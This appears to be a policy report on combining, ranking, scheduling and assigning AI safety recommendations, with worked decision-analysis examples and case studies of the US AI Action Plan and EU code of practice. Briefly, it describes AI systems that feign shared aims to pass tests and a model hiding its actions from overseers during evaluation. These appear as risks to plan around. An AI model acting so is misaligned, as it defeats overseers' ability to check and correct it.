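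Todd starts from people's disagreements instead. He looks for measures that are helpful or at least roughly neutral on many views, and picks those that are most neglected relative to their potential benefit, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. For example, he asks people to work out how a slowdown would operate and build a coalition for it, but he doesn't ask for a slowdown now. He argues that an extra year could be especially valuable if it came when AI systems were starting to speed up their own development.

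A disputed action often has a preparatory part that opponents can accept. Barnett and Scher would like a halt, but recognise that there isn't enough political will for one, so they mainly ask states to preserve the option. They think people who aren't worried about misaligned AI should also support an off switch, because the monitoring it involves would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They accept that a government could abuse the switch, but hope careful design and multilateral enforcement can prevent this. Someone whose main fear is authoritarian rule may want to see that design before agreeing that the switch is low-regret.

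Decision theory has a precise version of this approach, called minimax regret. The regret of an action is the difference between its score and the best score that any available action could have achieved in the same world:

regret(a, w) = max_b score(b, w) − score(a, w)

Here a is the action under consideration, w is a possible state of the world, and b runs through all the available actions. The planner finds each action's largest regret, then chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. In the following invented example, nobody knows how to control advanced AI in world A. In world B it is fairly easy to control, and the main danger is misuse.

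| Action | Score in A | Score in B | Regret in A | Regret in B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare verification | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Halt now | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Speed up defensive uses | 2 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Preparing verification is chosen under this rule because it is nearly as good as the best action in each world, though it is the best in neither. The rule suits a divided group because its members don't have to agree on how likely each world is.

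Individual members may still reasonably object. If p is the probability of world A, the expected scores are 6 + p for verification, 10p for the halt and 9 − 7p for defensive uses. Verification has the highest expected score only if p is between 37.5% and about 67%. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of world A should prefer to halt now, and someone who thinks there is a 10% chance should prefer to speed up defensive uses. For either of them, minimax regret is a compromise with other people, which they may not want to make when human survival is at stake.

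The result also depends on which actions are in the table. Suppose someone adds a race to build superintelligence, which scores −5 in world A and 15 in world B. The best score in world B rises from 9 to 15, so the largest regret becomes 9 for verification, 15 for the halt, 8 for defensive uses and 15 for the race. The rule now recommends defensive uses, even though the only change was to add an option that it doesn't recommend. A group that uses this method should therefore agree on the list of actions before anyone calculates a score.

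### Too weak for the worst case

A more serious objection is that the actions everyone can accept may not be enough. Barnett and Scher say that many people support measures for responding to urgent threats, such as an escaped AI system, but that these measures alone are insufficient. They think the field probably needs a substantial halt before it understands AI well enough to continue safely.

In the invented example, preparing verification scored 7 in world A because states still had time to use it. Suppose instead that everyone in world A dies unless states halt immediately. Preparing verification and speeding up defensive uses then both score 0 there, which gives each a largest regret of 10. The halt's largest regret is still 9, so the rule now recommends halting. Whether preparation is low-regret depends on how much time is left, and people with different theories often disagree about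 that.

Selecting for agreement also tends to remove strong measures, because a measure that changes a lot is more likely to draw an objection. If nine theories each independently ruled out a fifth of the candidates, only about 13% (0.8⁹) would survive, and these might be mostly training courses and research grants. Todd's preference for measures that matter in the most dangerous scenarios helps, but it can only be applied to the measures that survive the objections.

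Convergence Analysis suggests preferring actions that serve several theories, such as raising public awareness of AI risk, as long as no theory is clearly best. If few or no such actions exist, it suggests going "all in" on one theory or a small compatible group. Fist and colleagues found a "surprisingly wide range" of measures that met their criteria, so it seems too early to give up on shared actions, though a planner should treat them as only the beginning of a plan.

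### A plan with branches

A branching plan starts with shared actions and specifies in advance what would lead to stronger ones. Convergence Analysis suggests that a robust theory of victory will probably be conditional, pursuing different endgames in different scenarios. Supporters of a halt and supporters of resilience can then sign the same plan, as long as they can agree on what would change its course.

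Fist and colleagues propose a small version. If governments need to pace AI development, they should first set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crosses one, governments would give it incentives to move resources away from the most dangerous research. The company could use those resources to make further automation safer or to spread the benefits of existing AI.

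Each branch needs an observable sign, someone with the authority to act on it and an action that is ready to use. Barnett and Scher show how demanding this is in their discussion of how an American national project might switch to a halt. The project would need warning signs that its leaders took seriously and a chain of command for responding to them. It would also have to persuade other countries' projects to stop. Its leaders might have to give up power, which would give them a reason to dismiss the warnings, so it makes sense to give an outside body the authority to declare that a threshold has been crossed.

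In the earlier example, whether it helps to wait for evidence depends on how reliable that evidence is. Suppose states prepare verification for a year, look for evidence about which world they are in, and then either call a halt or speed up defensive uses. Waiting lowers the score by one point. If the evidence is always right, the plan scores 9 in world A and 8 in world B, compared with 7 and 6 for verification alone. If the evidence is wrong a quarter of the time, the average score is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7 in world A and 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × (−1) = 5.75 in world B. The plan then does no better than verification alone in world A and slightly worse in world B.

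The most important evidence may also be the least reliable. Barnett and Scher expect advanced AI systems to be able to pretend convincingly that they share their developers' aims. A test could then point to world B when the truth is world A. A cautious planner would require stronger evidence for continuing than for stopping, although this raises the chance of an unnecessary halt.

The plan can also end up with too many branches. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes how planners build scenarios from "strategic parameters", meaning uncertain features of the world that matter for AI governance. Four parameters with three possible values each give 81 scenarios. Most won't need their own branch, because they call for the same action. The planner can keep only the parameters that would change what somebody does.

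Some early steps close off later branches. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. A publicly announced national project could make China start its own race, and China might then refuse an inspection treaty it would have accepted a year earlier. But an early step can also make a later branch easier. Barnett and Scher note that if the US government had already brought its AI developers together in one project, it would have fewer developers to stop. Planners should check each shared action for such effects before calling it low-regret.

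### Separate plans with a common map

People who can't agree on the signs for a branch can still keep separate plans and share a map of how the plans relate. Delaney and colleagues outline such a map. It links uncertain questions, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between states, to the overall visions that the answers favour, and links those visions to policy objectives. A reader who changes their mind about one of the questions can see which recommendations to reconsider.

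Barnett and Scher list the assumptions behind their plan in a form that would fit on such a map. They assume, for example, that a lasting international halt is politically and technically possible, that alignment is hard, and that defensive technology will often fall short. They also assume that a US victory in a race to superintelligence would be about as bad as a Chinese one, because the winner probably couldn't control what it had built. Someone who rejects that last assumption could draw the opposite conclusion about what to do from the same evidence about Chinese progress.

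With separate plans, a single mistake is less likely to affect all of them, and nobody has to pretend to agree. Their main drawback is that they may undo each other. A foundation can fund research on both halting AI development and using AI for defence, but a government can't halt development and race to superintelligence at the same time. A common map would show this conflict, but someone would still have to decide which plan to follow.

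Stating the common ground in more general terms also leaves the decision to be made. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two requirements for humanity to realise the benefits of AI. People need a way of living alongside AI in which they keep meaningful control over their lives, and competing powers need enough stability to build it. Both would be good goals for the top of a common map, because supporters of all four theories could probably accept them. But supporters of a halt and supporters of a national lead would each claim that only their own strategy meets these goals.

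### Should the field have one central plan?

Some people think the field should try harder to agree. A newcomer to AI safety asked about 30 people working in the field for the overall plan and found no consensus on one. In 2025, the newcomer argued for a single plan that everyone can see and improve, and said that even a bad plan would be useful because its gaps would be visible. If the plan said that governments will enforce the safety methods researchers discover, but nobody could explain how, funders would know where to send people and money. Organisations would also notice when they were duplicating each other's work, and newcomers would know which skills to learn.

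One objection to a central plan is that if it rests on a false assumption about how AI will develop, the whole field makes the same mistake. Supporters reply that the plan can set aside money for alternatives. This meets the objection if people who reject the plan's main assumptions control that money, since the plan's own authors would probably fund variations on their own ideas.

Another objection is that a plan adopted too early could shut out an unusual idea that would have worked better. To reduce this risk, people could replace the plan whenever they find a better one, or even agree to go two years without a main plan and see which ideas do best. This only partly answers the objection, because changing a document is much easier than changing what people do. A researcher may have trained for years in a field that the new version drops, and a legislature may have passed a law based on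 the old one.

The proposal also asks critics who find a flaw to offer a better alternative. This is sensible when the flaw is a gap that others could fill, but risky when the plan might do harm, because a harmful plan may need to be stopped before anyone has a replacement.

In his 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials can't agree on all their values, compare every option and then choose the best. They do better to compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, take a small step and correct it later. They can also agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. In Lindblom's example, American liberals supported wider old-age insurance because they wanted a stronger welfare state, while conservatives hoped it would reduce trade unions' demands for private pensions.

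This is a good defence of shared actions, such as the security measures both experts at the start of this section wanted. It also suggests that planners needn't settle the endgame before they begin. Supporters of a central plan can reply that small steps are safe only if people survive their mistakes and have time to correct them. Todd says that losing control of a sufficiently powerful autonomous AI is a mistake that "can only be made once". This reply is convincing for irreversible decisions, such as whether to let AI systems take over AI research, but much weaker for the deadline in a reporting rule, which a legislature can change next year.

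The hardest objection is that agreement on paper doesn't make organisations act together. An advocate who has tried to coordinate American AI safety groups found the effort somewhat helpful but limited, because the groups have different funders, principles and interests. Telling each group what the others are doing won't make them all switch to one task. None of the replies answers this objection, because a better document doesn't change who pays the staff or what a charity has promised its donors.

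A ministry or a foundation can choose one theory, or a set of branches, and act on it despite the disagreement, because it can make funding from its own budget depend on the plan. Independent groups are more likely to agree on a common map and a few particular actions than on a single plan. For example, a group that wants a halt and one that wants a deal between the United States and China could jointly pay for research on verification. Each would keep its own plan, and they could agree in writing what the research should achieve and when they will decide whether to continue.

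## How are recommendations ranked, put in order and assigned?

Once a ministry or foundation has chosen its goals, it has to decide which measures are most valuable, which to start first and who should carry them out. These are separate decisions. For example, a measure of modest value may have to come first if a more valuable one can't work without it.

### Adding weighted scores

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a group of methods for choosing between options when several objectives matter. The standard version is a weighted sum, which the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) explains for British officials:

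V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Each v is an option's score on one criterion, such as feasibility, and each w is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1, and V is the option's overall value.

In the following invented example, two officials score three measures from 1 to 5 on risk reduction, feasibility and neglectedness (how little other people are already doing). They agree on every score but weight the criteria differently. The first official gives risk reduction a weight of 0.5, feasibility 0.3 and neglectedness 0.2. The second cares more about what the government can get done, so she swaps the weights for risk reduction and feasibility.

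| Measure | Risk reduction | Feasibility | Neglectedness | First official's total | Second official's total | Product of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 30 |
| Alignment research | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 45 |
| Treaty with verification | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 20 |

For incident reporting, the first official's total is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.4. This official ranks alignment research first, the treaty second and reporting last. The second official ranks reporting first, alignment research second and the treaty last. Multiplying the scores puts alignment research first, reporting second and the treaty last. The three calculations therefore give three different orders from the same scores.

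A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. If the treaty had no chance and scored 0 for feasibility, the first official's total for it would still be 3.3, almost level with incident reporting. To prevent this, a planner can set a minimum score for each criterion and remove any measure that falls below it before adding up the scores.

The sum also requires "preferential independence", which Morton regards as critical to this kind of scoring in *Multiattribute value elicitation*. It means that how much of one criterion people would give up for more of another doesn't depend on a third. The Government Analysis Function suggests watching for people who say "it depends" when they compare criteria. For example, an official asked how much it is worth to make a measure easier to pass could reasonably reply that it depends on whether the measure would reduce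 any risk, but a weighted sum gives the measure points for being easy to pass even if it would achieve nothing.

The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) recommends swing weighting, in which analysts weight each criterion by how much it matters to go from the worst option to the best on that criterion. Inexperienced analysts often weight criteria by how important they sound instead. In the guide's example of buying a family car, safety is obviously important, but it shouldn't affect the choice much if all the cars on offer are about equally safe. The criterion with the most significant swing gets 100 points, and one whose swing matters half as much gets 50. The analyst then scales the points so that they add up to 1.

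A weight is meaningful only in relation to the range of scores it applies to. In the invented example, feasibility scores run from 1 to 5, while scores on the other two criteria span only two points each. Suppose an analyst rescales every criterion so that the worst measure scores 0 and the best scores 100, but keeps the second official's weights. Alignment research now comes first with 65 points, and reporting and the treaty tie at 50, even though nobody has changed their mind. To keep the second official's original order, the analyst would have to raise the weight on feasibility from 0.5 to about 0.67.

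The example is too crude for real use by British standards. Official guidance rejects "simple scoring and weighting" because it lacks transparency and objectivity. The example doesn't define a 3 for feasibility, so two officials could give the same score for different reasons. A planner could define it as "a legislature elsewhere has passed a similar measure", for instance. British departments can use even a proper MCDA only to narrow down a long list of options for public spending. They then have to compare the shortlisted options by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis.

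### Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders who choose between causes often multiply instead. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed this approach around 2013 for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt defined the factors formally in 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses Cotton-Barratt's version, which estimates the good that one extra dollar or worker would do:

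good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, and multiplying them gives the value of each extra dollar because their other units cancel out. Suppose that solving a whole problem is worth 1,000 points, that people already spend $20 million a year on it, and that doubling this would solve 10% of it. Solving 1% of the problem is then worth 10 points (importance), 1% more money solves 0.1% of it (tractability), and an extra $200,000 is 1% more money (neglectedness). The extra $200,000 therefore buys one point. If people already spent $200 million a year, the same point would cost $2 million.

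The formula suits problems with diminishing returns, especially logarithmic ones, where each doubling of the money solves about the same share of the problem. Some AI safety measures don't have diminishing returns. Half an inspection system for a treaty may be almost useless, so the last million dollars could achieve more than the first. A 2018 post, *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, argues that even diminishing returns don't guarantee that money does more good in neglected areas. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only if other people neglect the problem for bad reasons. A proposal may be neglected because it wouldn't work, in which case it isn't worth funding.

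How narrowly a planner defines a measure also affects its score. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, and that someone with a motive could exploit this. "Incident reporting" has many advocates, but "incident reporting for models that companies use only internally" has far fewer, so it would score higher for neglectedness. Comparisons are fair only between records with about the same level of detail.

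The invented example multiplies ratings from 1 to 5, but a measure rated 5 for feasibility isn't necessarily five times as feasible as one rated 1. 80,000 Hours deals with this by using a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean a tenfold difference, and adding the scores instead of multiplying them. If the officials' ratings were on that scale, alignment research would total 11 and the other two measures 10 each. That one-point difference would mean that alignment research does about 3.2 times as much good per dollar as incident reporting. Multiplying the ratings gives 45 and 30, a ratio of only 1.5.

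O'Brien and colleagues face the same difficulty in their survey of research areas, because they multiply average levels of agreement with two statements. An answer of "agree" (4) doesn't express an opinion twice as strong as "disagree" (2). They were right, though, to leave out a separate factor for neglectedness. To measure tractability, they asked what another $10 million would achieve, and the answer already depends on how much money the area has.

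These scores are imprecise. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a comparison only when the totals differ by at least four points, which means a hundredfold difference in impact. It treats a gap of three points or fewer as a close call, so a planner who followed this rule would call all three measures in the example equal.

### Testing whether a ranking holds

Sensitivity analysis tests whether changing the uncertain inputs changes the order. Analysts usually start by moving one input at a time to its highest and lowest plausible values, then try combinations. They also look for the input value at which the decision changes. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, calls this a switching value and defines it as the value at which an option stops being worth the money.

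In the invented example, suppose neglectedness keeps its weight of 0.2, and risk reduction and feasibility share the remaining 0.8. Reporting comes first if risk reduction gets less than 0.35, alignment research if it gets between 0.35 and 0.7, and the treaty if it gets more than 0.7. If the weight of neglectedness can also change, and every combination of weights is equally likely, each measure comes first in exactly a third of cases. The scores alone therefore don't show which measure is best.

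No combination of weights puts alignment research alone in last place, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree not to drop it first. The choice between reporting and the treaty depends only on the weight given to feasibility. Reporting ranks higher whenever that weight is above one third, however the officials divide the rest.

A ranking that survives such tests is robust to the changes tested, but it may still be wrong. If both officials overestimated how much alignment research reduces risk, and its true score for risk reduction was 3, it would come last under the first official's weights, with a weighted score of 3.0. Varying the weights would not reveal this mistake, because it lies in a score that both officials accepted. The analysis also doesn't test whether a fourth measure would have beaten all three.

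In an example from the UK government guide to MCDA, option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5, but after a modest change in the weights, C wins by 83 to 82.5. However, C's score on the first criterion is 40 in one table and 80 in the later ones. With a score of 40, C would get 68.5 points under the old weights and 75 under the new ones, so A would win both times. The inconsistent entry matters more here than the change in weights, so it makes sense to check the data before holding a workshop about the weights.

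Switching values also help officials decide what to investigate next. Under the first official's weights, the treaty would overtake alignment research if its feasibility score rose from 1 to about 2.4. A few conversations with Chinese and American negotiators might show whether the higher score is realistic, and would probably be more useful to the officials than another discussion of whether a weight should be 0.5 or 0.45.

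### Choosing a set under one budget

A planner with money for several measures has to compare combinations of them, because the top few on the list may not work best together. Some measures overlap, so funding both adds less than their separate scores combined. Others achieve little unless another measure is also in place. The budget is also limited, so an expensive measure may displace two cheaper ones that would have done more together.

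The Government Analysis Function's starting point is to divide each measure's benefit by its cost, then fund measures from the highest ratio down until the money runs out. This requires a benefit scale on which zero means no benefit and 20 points are worth twice as much as 10. The totals of 3.4, 4.0 and 3.6 can't be used this way because the lowest possible score was 1. The benefit score must also exclude cost. If "feasible" partly means "cheap", dividing by cost counts cost twice.

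Suppose a foundation has $10 million and the four options below, again with invented numbers. The verification technology would work only with data from the reporting system.

| Measure | Cost ($ million) | Benefit | Benefit per $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification technology | 4 | 18, or 0 without incident reporting | 4.5 |
| Alignment research | 5 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Training for auditors | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
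| Incident reporting | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |

If the foundation went down the list in order, it would fund verification and alignment research for $9 million and have too little left for anything else. It would get 38 points on paper but only 20 in practice, because the verification technology would have no data to work with.

To find the best set, let xᵢ be 1 if the foundation buys measure i and 0 if it doesn't. With benefits bᵢ, costs cᵢ and budget B, the problem is to

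maximise Σ bᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B and x(verification) ≤ x(reporting)

The last condition rules out buying verification without reporting. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem. The best affordable set is verification, reporting and training, which costs exactly $10 million and is worth 32 points. It includes the measure with the lowest ratio and leaves out the one with the largest benefit.

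The next best set, alignment research and training, is worth 30 points, so a small overlap could change the result. If auditors and incident reports would uncover many of the same problems, the planner might subtract 3 points from any set that contains both. The first set would then be worth 29 points, and the second would rank higher. A slightly larger budget would make a much bigger difference, because $11 million would buy alignment research, verification and reporting, for a total of 42 points. A planner who notices this should tell the foundation's board before it fixes the budget.

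A person can compare every combination of four measures by hand, but fifty measures have 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a quadrillion. Software can search for the best combination and account for simple dependencies between measures. The Government Analysis Function warns that no such method can represent every relationship between options, so people still have to discuss the result. It also recommends comparing very cheap and very expensive options in separate groups, because benefit scores are too coarse to cover both. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100, a $50,000 study would have to score 0 or 1, while a billion-dollar programme could score 60. A plan with both research grants and a treaty inspectorate would need at least two groups, each with its own budget.

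Planners often delete options that are worse than another option on every criterion. This is risky before they have checked costs and dependencies, since a better measure may depend on a cheap one with low scores. The Green Book likewise tells British officials that a ranking alone isn't enough to make a decision, and that they also have to consider risks, effects they can't express in money, and who gains and loses.

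### Deciding what comes first in time

Priority determines which measures the planner protects if money runs short, while sequence determines when work on each one starts. Under the first official's weights, incident reporting scored lowest of the three. But suppose the treaty's inspectors would check each country's declarations against its incident reports. The reporting system would then have to exist before anyone could test the inspections, so it would come first in the sequence despite its low score. It would also be harder to cut, because cutting it would mean losing the treaty too.

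To put a larger plan in order, the planner lists the measures that depend on nothing and crosses them off, then does the same with measures whose prerequisites have all been crossed off, until none are left. If the process gets stuck, two or more measures depend on each other. For example, states might refuse to fund verification technology until there is a treaty, and refuse to negotiate a treaty until verification works. The planner can resolve this by splitting off a small first step, such as a prototype that a foundation pays for.

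Durations turn this order into a timetable. An action can start as soon as the last of its prerequisites has finished:

earliest start of an action = latest finishing time among its prerequisites

Suppose a reporting law and system take 12 months, verification technology then takes another 18, diplomatic preparation takes 24 months and can start at once, and concluding the treaty takes 6 months once everything else is ready.

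| Action | Has to wait for | Duration | Earliest start | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting law and system | Nothing | 12 months | Month 0 | Month 12 |
| Verification technology | Reporting | 18 months | Month 12 | Month 30 |
| Diplomatic preparation | Nothing | 24 months | Month 0 | Month 24 |
| Concluding the treaty | Verification and preparation | 6 months | Month 30 | Month 36 |

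The critical path is the longest chain of actions that have to follow one another, here reporting, verification and treaty. It takes 36 months, and any delay along it delays the treaty. For example, if the legislature takes three months longer to pass the reporting law, the treaty comes three months later. The diplomats could take up to six months longer without delaying the treaty. Extra money would therefore bring the treaty forward if it sped up the reporting system, but not if it sped up the diplomats.

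The best way to shorten a critical path is often to split an action. Perhaps engineers can spend 10 of their 18 months designing the verification technology before they need any real reports. If they start at once, they can begin the remaining 8 months of testing in month 12 and finish in month 20. The treaty is then ready in month 30. This saves six months, not ten, because the diplomats' work is now the slowest part, and any further savings have to come from shortening it.

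Such timetables are usually too optimistic. The Green Book requires British officials to lengthen their estimates of project times because appraisals have proved over-optimistic. Twelve months looks optimistic for a reporting law and a working system, since passing the law alone can take more than a year. If reporting took 22 months, the treaty in the original timetable would come in month 46.

Some work should also start early because it is slow, even if nothing else is waiting for it yet. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders spend under $10 million on independent tests for dangerous capabilities, oversight tools and similar work in the first two years, with larger security programmes to follow in years two to five. Eight research areas seemed highly important to the experts in their survey but too hard to advance with $10 million in two years, so a planner who funds only what can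 show results by next year will never get to them.

### Giving each action an owner

BlueDot Impact describes a plan as an answer to "who does what, when, how and why?" The "why" includes the owner's reasons for acting, which planners easily overlook. For example, naming NIST as the owner of the American safety bill would have done little more than complete the record, because NIST didn't want to enforce anything.

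Saeri and colleagues combined ability, duty and causal influence in one rating of responsibility, but a planner should judge them separately for each action. An AI company's failure to act may let an accident happen, and many people would say the company has a duty to prevent it, but the company can't bind its competitors. Only a legislature can do that within a country, and only governments can do it between countries. If the body that should act lacks the power to do so, the plan needs an earlier action, with its own owner, to give it that power.

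The timetable above could have these owners.

| Action | Owner | Power the owner needs | If the owner doesn't act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the reporting law | Legislature | To impose duties on developers | Large customers demand reports in their contracts |
| Run the reporting system | Regulator | To demand records and fine companies | An independent body collects voluntary reports |
| Develop verification technology | Government research agency | To spend money and test in real data centres | A foundation pays a university group |
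| Prepare the ground for talks | Foreign ministry | To make offers to other states | Researchers from both countries meet unofficially |
| Conclude the treaty | Heads of government | To sign, and to get the treaty ratified | A smaller group of states goes ahead |

The timetable combined the law and the system into one action, but they need different owners, because a legislature has to pass the law and a regulator has to run the system. When one action has several owners, each can usually wait for the others to act.

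Most of the fallbacks are weaker than the original action. Voluntary reports will miss the companies with the most to hide, and a smaller treaty may leave out the state that matters most. But the fallbacks still keep a single refusal from stopping everything after it.

Owners may also lack a reason to hurry, because the harm would mostly fall on other people. Publishing the deadline and naming an official who has to explain delays to the legislature might correct this, but a deadline that only the owner knows about won't.

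BlueDot suggests that a specific plan will probably exclude some of the people who now work on AI safety. Checking for such exclusions is an uncomfortable but useful test, because a plan that includes every existing project probably lists the field's work without prioritising it.

### Triggers that change the plan

With triggers, the owners know when to move to another branch of the plan and don't have to negotiate a response during an emergency.

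Water managers call one version of this adaptive policy pathways. For each action, they specify the conditions under which it would stop being good enough and the action that would follow. For example, they might raise a dyke now, watch the sea level, and build a barrier if the water gets too high for the dyke. In AI safety, officials could read every incident report themselves until there were more than, say, 50 a week, then switch to automated sorting with human checks.

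An if-then commitment applies the same idea to the capabilities of AI systems. A developer promises to have particular safeguards in place, or stop work on a model, if the model can do a certain dangerous thing. Todd recommends agreeing on such red lines, with responses ranging from reporting to the government to turning off the model or a broader slowdown. He thinks even voluntary red lines help, because people quickly get used to capabilities that would have alarmed them a couple of years earlier.

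A few triggers for the example plan might look like this.

| Trigger | Who declares it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A model hides its actions from its overseers in a safety evaluation | The outside evaluator | The developer stops using the model for research until it has fixed the problem and the model passes new tests |
| Inspectors miss more than one in ten staged violations in a trial | The agency that runs the trial | Negotiators drop the limits that need this technology and propose simpler ones, such as a count of chips |
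| AI systems complete half of a company's research projects without human help | The regulator | Companies report every week, and the government begins the slowdown that it has prepared |

The first row also needs a rule for unclear results. If the evaluator can't tell whether a model hid something, a cautious plan counts the test as failed, because otherwise the developer would benefit from tests that are hard to interpret.

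A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time for the response. If a capability doubles every D months and the response takes L months, the trigger has to be well below the dangerous level:

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(L/D)

METR tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that this length has doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for cyber tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time.

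Suppose a government decides that AI systems able to complete month-long projects, or about 160 hours of work, require a safeguard that takes a year to introduce. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold in that year, so the government should start introducing the safeguard when systems can complete 20-hour tasks. With METR's doubling time of 89 days, this trigger should be about 9 hours. In May 2026, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it might not be possible to confirm when systems reach 20 hours. For a treaty that takes three years, the same calculation gives a trigger of less than 20 minutes even with the four-month doubling time, so preparation would have to start straight away.

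### How often to revise the plan

The same figures suggest that a plan goes out of date quickly. In a year, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete grows about sevenfold at the UK institute's rate and about seventeenfold at METR's. An annual review could therefore rely on estimates made when AI systems were much less capable. These measurements cover a limited set of tasks and don't directly show how dangerous a system is, but they are a good reason to review the plan more than once a year.

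A sensible schedule would have someone watch the triggers continuously and the owners review scores, durations and trigger levels every three or four months, which is about one doubling. This review can be short, since it mainly has to establish which assumptions have failed, whether the critical path has changed, and whether any estimate is now close to its switching value. Once a year, or after a serious trigger, the planner would go back to the goals and choose the whole set of recommendations again.

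Changing the set itself more often would do harm, because researchers need years to build up a team and a regulator can't redesign its reporting system every quarter. A foundation that has promised five years of money can use the reviews to decide what the next instalment should pay for, without reopening the whole grant.

It also helps to agree in advance how much better a new set has to be to justify changing the plan. In the budget example, the two best sets were worth 32 and 30 points, and a small revision to one score could reverse their order. If the foundation had already hired people for the second set, dismissing them for an apparent gain of two points would be a mistake, since the scores aren't that accurate and the change would cost money. A gain of ten points, like the one from the extra million dollars, would be worth the disruption.

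## What happened when governments and expert panels tried it?

In 2025 and 2026, governments and expert groups made at least five attempts to combine many people's advice on AI into one document. The White House invited public comments for a national plan, and about a thousand participants helped the European Commission write a code of practice. Scientists from rival countries agreed on research priorities in Singapore. Another group, led by Yoshua Bengio, summarised the evidence on AI risks for governments, and California's governor asked four experts how to strengthen the state's laws. These attempts are worth comparing by whom the organisers consulted, how they merged proposals, how they handled conflicts, and whether the resulting document set priorities, named who was responsible and gave dates.

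### The US AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, six months after President Trump ordered it. His order had already set the aim of sustaining American dominance in AI and removing obstacles to it. After the public consultation closed, officials had about 130 days to read 10,068 submissions and write the 28-page plan. They published the submissions and the plan, but not how they used the submissions to write it.

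IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, compared the plan with the comments of 755 organisations. It found three common requests in the plan: AI education and retraining, more data centres with the electricity to run them, and cooperation between government and industry. The plan left out three other common requests, which were guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. Copyright was the most frequent concern of all and had dominated the comments from individuals.

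The White House also added aims of its own. It made action against "woke AI" one of the plan's main themes, though few organisations had prioritised it. It also asked the federal budget office to work with agencies so that they consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding, and limit that funding if the rules might make it less effective.

The aims set beforehand probably explain much of this selection. The administration already wanted more power stations, as some organisations requested, but limits on high-risk uses were the kind of rule that the order was meant to prevent. It's also hard to tell whether the successful requests had any influence. Trump had signed two executive orders on AI education and training for skilled trades before the plan came out, so it might have included these topics even if nobody had written in about them.

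IAPP and IFP read the same public comments differently, so even what the plan added to them is uncertain. IAPP says the plan went further than the comments on export controls and on faster permits for data centres, partly through weaker environmental rules. But in its database of the comments, IFP found that faster permits and a narrower environmental review law were both key themes, and most of its entries on export controls would strengthen them. If officials had published a record of what they took from the comments, anyone could have checked what the plan added.

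The organisations disagreed about whether the government should mainly promote AI or also restrain it, and the plan mostly favoured promotion. It took no position on copyright. Trump said in his speech presenting the plan that copyright enforcement shouldn't go so far that it inhibits innovation, but he left this out of the document that agencies are supposed to follow.

The plan names a lead agency for many of its actions, which makes it more useful than a list of themes. But some of those agencies may not be able to do the work. IAPP notes that the plan relies heavily on the standards agency NIST, which had lost staff and money, and that it's unclear how the education and labour departments would carry out their tasks while the administration was restructuring federal agencies. The plan sets few dates and doesn't rank its actions.

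It also has no legal force. But on the same day, Trump signed three executive orders that do bind agencies, covering "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres and exports of American AI. These orders are the closest thing to a published ranking, because they show which parts the president wanted done first. One of them concerned an aim that few of the organisations had put forward.

### The EU code of practice

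The European Commission had a more specific aim, a code of practice explaining how companies that develop general-purpose AI models could fulfil the duties the EU's AI Act had already imposed on them. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024, including AI companies, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. They divided into four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on the most serious risks. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code.

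The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and collected comments on each. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that this gave the industry too much influence.

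Because the drafts are public, readers can follow a dispute through them. One of the most heated was about whether developers must always assess their models for large-scale discrimination.

| Version | What it did with large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Listed it among the systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Kept it, but only for illegal discrimination |
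| Third draft, March 2025 | Moved it to a second list of risks that developers could consider |
| Final text, July 2025 | Left it off the list of four risks that developers must always assess, but made them consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for others |

Civil society groups protested against the third draft, as did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act. The final text gave them part of what they wanted. A developer can't ignore fundamental rights altogether, but it has more freedom to conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination than to conclude the same about cyberattacks.

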